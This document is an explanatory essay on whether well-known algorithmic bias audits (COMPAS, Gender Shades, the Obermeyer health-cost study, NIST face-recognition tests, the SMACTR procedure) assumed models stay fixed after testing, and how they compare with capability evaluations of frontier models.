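# The static-artifact assumption in algorithmic audits, and the capability evaluations that followed

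## What are algorithmic audits and capability evaluations?

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system's behaviour or development against a standard. Many of the best-known audits published between 2018 and 2021 were bias audits, which compare a system's errors or decisions across groups of people. An auditor might check whether face-analysis software makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

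A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it usually does. AI companies and outside testers run these evaluations on the most advanced models, largely to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

Critics have used capability evaluations to find fault with the earlier bias audits. They argue that the audits rested on a static-artifact assumption, the premise that a model stays as it was when tested, so that one test describes it. The phrase is a critic's, and the auditors did not use it about their own work, so anyone checking the criticism has to infer the assumption from what the auditors wrote and did.

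### Models and the products around them

A trained model is a mathematical function whose weights, the numbers inside it, are set by a learning program rather than by hand. The program runs through many examples and adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the examples well enough. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that a language model with frozen weights does not learn from its conversations with users. In that narrow sense, a released version of a model is static.

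The simplest models to audit are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few fixed categories, such as spam or not spam. Companies often sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and get outputs back. The customer never sees the model's weights, and an outside auditor usually doesn't either.

A product combines a model with other software, default settings, instructions and the people who act on the results. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute about a setting that could be changed without changing the model. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have set the required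 confidence for a match at 99%, as the company recommended for public-safety work. The testers replied that they had used the product's default of 80%.

A system's risks also depend on its intended use, meaning the task and setting its developer says it was made for. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes this concept from medical device regulation and notes that the same image-recognition algorithm could carry very different risks depending on whether it is meant to find cats or tumours.

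The idea is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it can do many tasks, including some its developer did not plan for, and the company that trains it is often not the one that builds products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability for its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the best, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

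### Where algorithmic audits came from

Some AI auditing descends from accounting and workplace safety inspection, but the external bias audit comes from field experiments on discrimination. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document how people of different races fared. There were few civil-rights laws to invoke, so the groups relied on evidence to persuade people. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large audits in which people went through the actual process of looking for a home, to see how much race affected their treatment.

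Later researchers often replaced the visits with letters. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer. They varied the names and kept the qualifications similar. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, reports that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call from the employer.

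Audit studies of hiring are good at establishing cause and effect because the researchers control what differs between applicants. They are weaker on what happens before and after the moment they measure. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although much further discrimination occurred after the first call. The method therefore already had a narrow scope before anyone applied it to software.

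In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) explicitly applied the audit method to software. They opened with SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Airline staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to put American's flights there. In 1984 US regulators ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. They argued that no company's code contains a line instructing it to discriminate, and that harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm runs on a particular set of data. They concluded that researchers should submit test cases and record the results, as the housing testers did.

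They outlined five ways to audit a platform. Researchers could read its code, ask ordinary users what it had shown them, send it automated requests, run fake accounts, or recruit people to act as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because researchers who automated the work faced legal risk under American computer-misuse law.

A housing audit in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company's system. This difference matters for the charge that audits assume a static artifact. If a single landlord reforms, the estimate for the city barely changes, but a finding about a single search engine can become outdated the day its owner edits the code. In an example from the 2014 proposal, the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google placed its own health service first in results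 for health queries. After some publicity, Google altered the ranking and the pattern stopped. Sandvig and colleagues therefore knew that the systems they proposed to audit could change, and they called for researchers, governments and others to audit platforms routinely.

### What counts as an audit, and who carries it out

People have used the term "audit" loosely ever since. Vecchione and colleagues complained in 2021 that almost any empirical study of an algorithm was being called an audit. Some of these studies were experiments in the old sense, which varied one trait and held the rest constant. Others ran a model on a labelled set of test cases and compared its accuracy across groups. A difference in accuracy between groups is not the same as an employer treating two equal applicants unequally, though both are called bias. Mökander defines an audit more strictly, as a structured process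 in which an auditor checks past or present behaviour against a standard set in advance. The auditor may examine a piece of software, an organisation or a person.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini gave the description of algorithmic audits that critics can most easily use. In a follow-up to Gender Shades, a 2018 bias audit of commercial face-analysis software, they wrote that an algorithmic audit collects and analyses outcomes from a "fixed algorithm or defined model" within a system. "Fixed" may state a condition of measurement: if the software changes halfway through a thousand queries, the results mix two systems and describe neither. Or it may express a belief that the software will stay the same after the audit. Only the second reading is the static-artifact assumption, and it fits poorly with the article as a whole, which is about how the audited products changed after their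 makers saw the results.

Auditors may also work for the company (internal auditors) or come from outside it (external auditors). According to Raji, Smart and colleagues, external audits tended to happen after deployment, when a system had already affected people, and the auditors could examine only its outputs, for example through an API. This is now called black-box access, while white-box access also includes the weights and training data. Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions of the system, and can intervene before launch.

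Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed an internal audit procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing, and reflection. They tried it on two hypothetical commissions. The first was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Among other failures, auditors would check whether it might exclude people with autism or people from cultures with different smiling habits. The second was a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could split up a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. In both, the auditors begin by writing down what the system is for and who could get hurt, and they may end by advising the company to drop the project.

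Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, observe that external auditors lack access, while internal auditors run a greater risk of collusion and managers may ignore their findings when these threaten the business.

### What a capability evaluation measures

In a capability evaluation, testers might give a language model the source code of many programs that they know contain a security flaw, ask it to find each flaw and write code that exploits it, and count the successes. A high score would mean that the model could be useful to someone trying to break into computer systems. It would not show whether any user will ever make such a request, or whether the model would do the same thing unasked.

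In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers run one set of tests for a model's dangerous capabilities and another for its propensity to use its capabilities for harm. They called the second set alignment evaluations. Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong.

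An auditor checking whether a system treats groups equally needs test cases that represent those groups and a correct answer for each case, and looks for a gap in results between groups. A tester measuring what a model could do needs hard tasks and a serious attempt to get the model to succeed at them. This attempt, called elicitation, uses prompting, tools, further training or more computation to bring out the model's full ability. If a face classifier fails on one group's photographs, the auditor has found a fault, but a language model's failure to exploit a security flaw is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried to make it succeed.

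An evaluation also involves less than an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it, and reserve "audit" for a systematic process that assures other people that a claim is true or a standard has been met. A capability evaluation can be one piece of evidence in an audit. Early advocates presented capability evaluations as a supplement to bias testing. Shevlane and colleagues listed measurements of gender and racial bias among the field's existing tools and proposed to add to them.

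### The criticism, in six claims

Mökander and colleagues made an early and careful version of this criticism. They argued that technology audits had developed around systems with a specific function in a well-defined setting, such as reading radiology images or detecting corporate fraud. A large language model has no single function to check and no single industry's rules to check it against. It may also show emergent abilities, which smaller models did not show and their scores did not predict, and in some cases it can keep learning from new data. Testing before release will therefore miss things, and testing after release may too, because, in their words, "Most existing AI auditing procedures are snapshots."

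A snapshot audit, as they use the term, describes a system at one date, even if the auditor comes back every year. A continuous audit follows performance over time, and they concluded that auditing a language model must include some continuous auditing. They thought that established ways of auditing an organisation's management would carry over well enough, but that the technical tests needed significant change.

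The charge as critics now press it against the bias audits goes further than this, and it bundles together several propositions that could be true or false separately. It holds that the auditors assumed the following:

1. The object is fixed. The model under test will remain the model in use. The Raji and Buolamwini phrase is evidence for this on one reading of it, and any auditor who recorded versions and dates because they expected updates is evidence against.

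2. One test is enough. This does not follow from the first claim. An auditor may expect a system to change and still test it only once, for want of money or access, so a single test is weak evidence of what the auditor believed.

3. The test comes before deployment. Here the answer may depend on which audits the critic has in mind, given that Raji, Smart and colleagues placed external audits mostly after deployment and designed their internal one for the period before launch.

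4. The task is known in advance. A bias audit of a classifier needs a task, because without one there is no such thing as an error to compare across groups. What needs checking is whether auditors carried the same habit over to models that had no single task.

5. Observed output shows ability. On this claim auditors took the answers a system gave as the measure of what it could do, and made no effort at elicitation. It counts as a fault only where the auditor wanted to know about ability. Someone who wants to know how a product treats its users has good reason to test it the way those users meet it.

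6. No level of ability needs to trigger action. Frontier developers have since adopted capability thresholds, defined levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will act. Bias auditors did have standards, and the internal kind of audit could end in a recommendation to abandon a product. Those standards concerned harm and unfairness, though, and the claim is that none of them would have registered a system that treated everyone alike and was dangerous because of how much it could do.

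## How did the best-known bias audits work?

The six claims are easier to check against particular audits than against a whole field. Three of the best-known audits examined a risk score for criminal defendants, software that labels faces as male or female, and an algorithm that picks patients for extra medical care. The risk score study came out in 2016, just before the period critics usually have in mind, but the other two cite it.

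### COMPAS, a risk score for defendants

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it dates from the 1990s and uses 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to prison. The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Equivant, formerly Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

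The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS by collecting scores that defendants had already received and looking up what happened to those people afterwards, without running the software. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, which produced the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to hold before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

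The reporters took their standard of a correct prediction from the developer. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a forecast of a new offence within two years, so ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It had a long enough record for 7,214 people. It treated any medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest, which gave these counts for black and white defendants:

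| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a medium or high score. It was 44.8% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score. It was 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

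ProPublica also repeated its analysis counting only high scores as predictions of re-arrest, and found that black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier crimes and later re-arrest, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe replied by calculating different percentages from the same table. Of the black defendants with medium or high scores, 63% had a new arrest, against 59% of the white defendants, so such a score meant about the same thing for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the score is equally accurate for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of racial bias. They thought the right test was calibration, which requires that defendants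 with the same score have the same chance of re-arrest whatever their race, and they found that COMPAS met it.

ProPublica stood by its findings and reported that Northpointe had dismissed the wrong predictions as irrelevant to people who work in criminal justice. The company had a point, since a judge sees only the score and cannot know which defendants will turn out to be false positives. But a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the chance of being rated a risk.

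Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their two standards conflict whenever the groups have different re-arrest rates. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of medium and high scores that prove correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

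FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Closing that gap requires letting the PPV or the false negative rate differ between the groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores without a cut-off. A score can be calibrated and have the same average in both groups for people with the same outcome only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate. The result also applies to human judges.

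Researchers have continued to study COMPAS. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a 2023 workshop paper, considers it under another fairness criterion, base rate tracking, and *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) is about racial disparities in how long people go before reoffending. In the original dispute, people argued about which errors matter and hardly discussed whether COMPAS might change after the test.

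ProPublica's results depend on which county used the product and how. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years, so the same label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A county that used that version would have needed its own audit.

### Gender Shades, a test of face-analysis software

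In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold through APIs, and they reported the results in *Gender Shades* (2018). Each service took a photograph and returned one label, male or female. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy results on existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers.

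Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide anyway. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, another benchmark. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a system could fail badly on them and lose very little in its overall score.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), partly because these had many women in parliament. Three people labelled the faces using dermatologists' six-point scale of skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They inferred each person's sex from name, title and appearance, and acknowledged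 that using only two labels does not adequately represent transgender people.

The results below are the percentage of faces in each group that each service labelled wrongly.

| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

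The overall figure is an average of the group figures, weighted by each group's share of the test set. For IBM the sum is 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3, which comes to 12.1%. The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that someone had tested the same IBM software on 1,000 faces in the proportions of the older IJB-A benchmark, and that its error rate within each group had stayed the same:

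| | Faces | Error rate | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 44 | 34.7% | 15.3 |
| Darker men | 160 | 12.0% | 19.2 |
| Lighter women | 202 | 7.1% | 14.3 |
| Lighter men | 594 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.1% | 50.6 |

The software now looks about 95% accurate, though it has not improved and still misclassifies more than a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a company could use an overall figure like this to argue that a product was ready for the market.

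Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament varied widely in skin type. Microsoft's service labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly but got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong. As a possible cause, Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

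The services, the photographs, the two possible labels and each company's cut-off for calling a face male or female stayed the same throughout the test. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that customers could not adjust the cut-off to choose which kind of error they would rather risk. The researchers deliberately picked easy pictures, with steady lighting and cooperative subjects, and expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs.

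### An algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues had far better access than either of the earlier teams. Their audit appeared in *Science* in October 2019, and *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints it for data science students. One of the four, Sendhil Mullainathan, had also run the 2004 résumé experiment.

The algorithm helps American health systems choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the insurance data that went into the algorithm, the scores it produced, and each patient's later health and costs. The hospital automatically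 put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score.

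The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its bias arose because the developer had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so predicted cost understated their need for care relative to White patients. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care even when they are insured, and to distrust and discrimination between patients and doctors.

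To see how much this mattered, they simulated a fairer selection, replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This experiment makes the audit more informative about causes than the other two. Buolamwini and Gebru measured a gap but could only guess at its origin, because they never saw the training data.

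An audit that accepted the developer's target would have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

The same difficulty applies to ProPublica's audit, which accepted re-arrest as the outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that crime figures partly reflect how closely the police watch different groups. If Broward County's police arrested black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% came from policing, and the dispute over error rates was based on a skewed measure. ProPublica could not check this from its table, which contained arrests but no independent record of offences.

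### Why a fixed task made the audits strong

In all three cases the auditors could list the possible mistakes before they began. A defendant with a medium or high score either was arrested again or wasn't. A face service could return only two labels. The health algorithm produced one number per patient, which the auditors could compare with that patient's later illnesses. They could therefore count every error without arguing about whether an answer was partly right, and compare the counts across groups.

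Each case also had a reference answer from outside the software, taken from court records, parliamentary websites or medical tests. These answers had weaknesses, as the arrest figures show, but a critic could identify the weakness and say which way it would skew the result.

Other people could also repeat the audits, though some were easier to repeat than others. ProPublica published its data and calculations, and *Predicting Crime*, a public teaching notebook, walks readers through a replication. Three years after the audit, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) used the published files to plot defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found an important error in the datasets that ProPublica had built to study re-arrest within two years.

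Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the patient records because of medical privacy, so they published their code with an artificial dataset. Before the study appeared, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result.

The 2017 figures in Gender Shades are harder to check because nobody outside the companies can rerun the old software. Once a company updates a service that customers reach through an API, outsiders who send it the same photographs are testing the new version. This is the practical reason to date such a test, as the two auditors did.

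### Which of the six claims the audits bear out

| The auditors assumed that... | COMPAS | Face software | Health algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model would stay as tested | Little evidence | No | No |
| one test was enough | Tested once | Tested once, with a call for monitoring | Tested again after a change |
| the test comes before deployment | No | No | No |
| the task is known in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they rejected the developer's target |
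| observed output shows ability | Yes, in method | Yes, in method | Partly |
| no level of ability needs to trigger action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These audits examined systems that were already in use. COMPAS had existed for well over a decade when ProPublica examined it, the facial-analysis services were on sale, and the health algorithm was being used to select patients. ProPublica's method could not have worked before deployment because it needed arrest records from the two years after each score.

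The audits also offer little evidence that the auditors expected the model to stay the same. ProPublica described scores from 2013 and 2014 and did not need to assume anything about later versions, although it wrote about "the algorithm" in the present tense, as if the findings still held in 2016. Buolamwini and Gebru called on companies to close the gaps the audit had found, which would have been pointless if the products could not change. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a replacement target that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

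Critics have a stronger case about the number of tests. ProPublica and Gender Shades each reported a snapshot, and neither set a schedule for retesting. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote in Gender Shades that monitoring the accuracy and use of such systems was necessary, but the audit included no procedure for doing so. A follow-up study repeated their test in 2018.

All three audits depended on knowing the task in advance. This was reasonable for these products; COMPAS, for example, can only score defendants. But a known task still leaves room for judgement. The health audit took the task from the programme's purpose, which was to help patients with complex needs, and on that basis criticised the quantity the developer had chosen to predict.

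ProPublica and Gender Shades analyzed the systems' outputs as given and did not try to elicit hidden abilities, which their question did not require. The health audit's retraining experiment comes closest to testing what a system could do, because it showed that the same data could support a fairer selection. But it trained new models to find a better design, rather than looking for hidden ability in the old one.

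None of the audits specified a level of ability that would call for action or set a pass mark for unfairness in advance, although American employment regulators had one in the four-fifths rule. Buolamwini and Gebru knew that police forces used face recognition for surveillance and wrote about the danger of false matches, but their test measured only errors. A service that labelled every face correctly would have received a perfect score, regardless of what the police or anyone else could do with it.

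## Were models tested only once, and before release?

The three audits examined products already in use, so the criticism that models were tested only before release does not apply to them. It applies better to the audit procedures and documents, from the same period, that companies were supposed to complete before a launch. Some of the auditors tested again in later years, so the criticism that models were tested only once does not apply to all of them either.

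### The 2018 repeat of Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper, with the company names removed, to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, and made it public the following February. Security researchers follow a similar order when they find a flaw in a program, so that its maker has time to fix it. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

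On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits of members of parliament through the new versions. They also tested Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police forces, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first audit. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

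| | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 |

All five services still did worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon mislabelled 31.37% of them and no lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was 8.66%, and Kairos's was 6.60%. The three companies from the first audit had cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and none had narrowed the gap between groups by getting worse at lighter-skinned men.

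Raji and Buolamwini attributed the improvements to the public naming of the companies. That is plausible, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they cannot serve as a proper control group. They may have been improving at the same pace as the named companies for unrelated reasons.

A company may also have improved on this test without improving much elsewhere. This is less likely because the auditors had not given their photographs to any company, but the original paper described the photographs well enough for IBM to build its own copy of the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM counting only answers with confidence scores above 99%. The disagreement over Amazon's mugshot matches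 was of the same kind.

The first two claims are wrong for Gender Shades, because the auditors expected the services to change and tested them again when they did. The second test used the same faces and the same two labels, and Microsoft was already close to a perfect score. Like the first test, it measured fairness on one task and could not detect a new ability.

The series also could not continue for every company. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market and switched its service off.

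### A government test with no closing date

The longest record of repeated testing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lists separate rounds in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013, each a snapshot. GCN (2018) reported that by the mid-2010s the technology was improving so fast that companies wanted more frequent tests. NIST therefore started a new test in 2017 with no end date. Developers could submit an algorithm at any time, but no more than once every 120 days, according to Identity Week.

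NIST tests face recognition, a different task from sorting faces into male and female. In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for anyone who resembles the person in a photograph. A false positive links two different people, and a false negative misses a true match.

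*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how NIST tests face recognition software. A developer submits finished software, and NIST first checks that it gives the same outputs on the agency's computers as on the developer's. NIST then runs it on large collections of photographs and publishes the error rates, including rates for particular groups of people. NIST reissues its report whenever a new algorithm completes the test, so that readers can compare all of them. It also limits submissions, which saves computing time and slows down developers who might use the scores to tune their software to the test.

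The same document contains one of the plainest statements of a static assumption from this period. NIST forbade the software to learn from the test photographs because customers nearly always use such software as shipped. Grother and colleagues explained that the model "is fixed until the software is upgraded." They treated the model as constant within a version, but they expected a new version before long and scheduled testing accordingly.

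In December 2019 NIST used this arrangement for a much larger study of demographic differences. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and images from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a cut-off set by the operator. Nearly all operators use one cut-off for everybody, so if the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, that group will have more false positives. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed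 by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data played a part, though NIST did not investigate causes. A few one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

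The industry objected to the way people read these ratios. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* describes the 2019 results as a snapshot and points to an algorithm that wrongly matched black women ten times as often as white men, but in only 0.1% of comparisons. The point about small percentages is fair for a phone, which makes one comparison at a time, but weaker for a database search. If the software compares a photograph with 10,000 others, all of people from the same group, an error rate of 0.01% would produce one false match on average, and a rate of 0.1% would produce ten.

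NIST had been reporting demographic results for one-to-one algorithms about once a month since 2017, hoping developers would close the gaps. Grother and colleagues were not sure many had, and thought developers mostly entered the test to show a low overall false negative rate. So repeated measurement does not by itself produce the kind of improvement that followed Gender Shades, and the difference may depend on which number a company wants to advertise.

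The tests are still running, under the newer name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and developers may now submit once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm with its submission date, which makes it harder to mistake an old result for a current one. More than 350 algorithms have gone through the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The demographic gaps have lasted too, according to a September report by Singal (2026), *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. June slides by Grother (2026), *Face Recognition*, show that among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

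This comes close to a continuous audit, but of the technology rather than of any product in use. NIST does not test finished commercial products, and developers decide what to submit and when. When NIST acquires new photographs, it normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on them. A police force that bought its software years ago therefore learns little from this year's table. Grother and colleagues advised owners to measure their own system on their own images. Relying on old software is risky. Grother showed two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match but two from 2024 and 2025 matched easily.

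The Lennon example also shows that testers of this period tracked growth in ability on tasks they had already chosen, where a better model was one that made fewer mistakes.

### Audits and documents for the period before launch

The third claim, that the test comes before deployment, fairly describes the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020. They called it SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages. They use two invented clients, the photo booth and the child-abuse screening tool, to show what auditors would do at each stage.

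1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the client's request, look at what has happened with similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review and an assessment of the social impact. At this stage they hardly touch the software.

2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, interview those people, and read whatever records exist of earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which matter most.

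3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the developers have produced all the documents the audit needs, including descriptions of the model and its training data. For the photo booth, the auditors would learn that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, which is a warning about older customers.

4. **Testing.** They look for inputs that make the system fail. With the screening tool, they would try a range of invented family profiles to see whether it had learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

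5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training pictures and a screen that asks customers for permission. The company might halt or cancel the screening tool. Finally, the auditors assemble a file from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues wrote that the testing stage shows how the system performs "at the time of the audit." A critic could quote that as evidence of the static-artifact assumption, and could add that none of the audit's five stages takes place after launch.

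Other passages in the same paper count against this reading. For the testing stage, Raji and colleagues recommended attacking products already on the market as well as those awaiting release, and updating the list of possible failures with the results. They warned that the data a system receives in use may differ from the data used to train and test it, a problem called distributional drift. They also told designers to expect reasonable and foreseeable misuse, and cited research on criminal justice and online journalism that had found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms.

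Raji and colleagues' examples from other industries also support monitoring after release. Makers of medical devices watch for problems after a sale and must keep revising their hazard analysis. Aerospace engineers know that complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless someone keeps watching. Raji and colleagues also described a difficulty particular to machine learning, in which a model is trained on data from its users and the updated model then affects those users. They could not have written this if they thought a model stays the same after launch.

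These passages show that the idea of testing after launch was present, but only as something that "can be a best practice". The paper sets no interval between tests and names no event, such as a new version, that would require one. Both clients were fictional, so the paper isn't evidence that any company followed the procedure before a launch, let alone after it. On the third claim, the critics are right about where SMACTR puts its effort, but wrong if they mean that its designers saw no reason to re-examine a system after launch.

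The documents that SMACTR auditors collect include model cards, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed two years before SMACTR. A model card is a one- or two-page summary that a developer publishes with a trained model. It gives test results, broken down by groups of people, and the information a buyer needs to interpret them.

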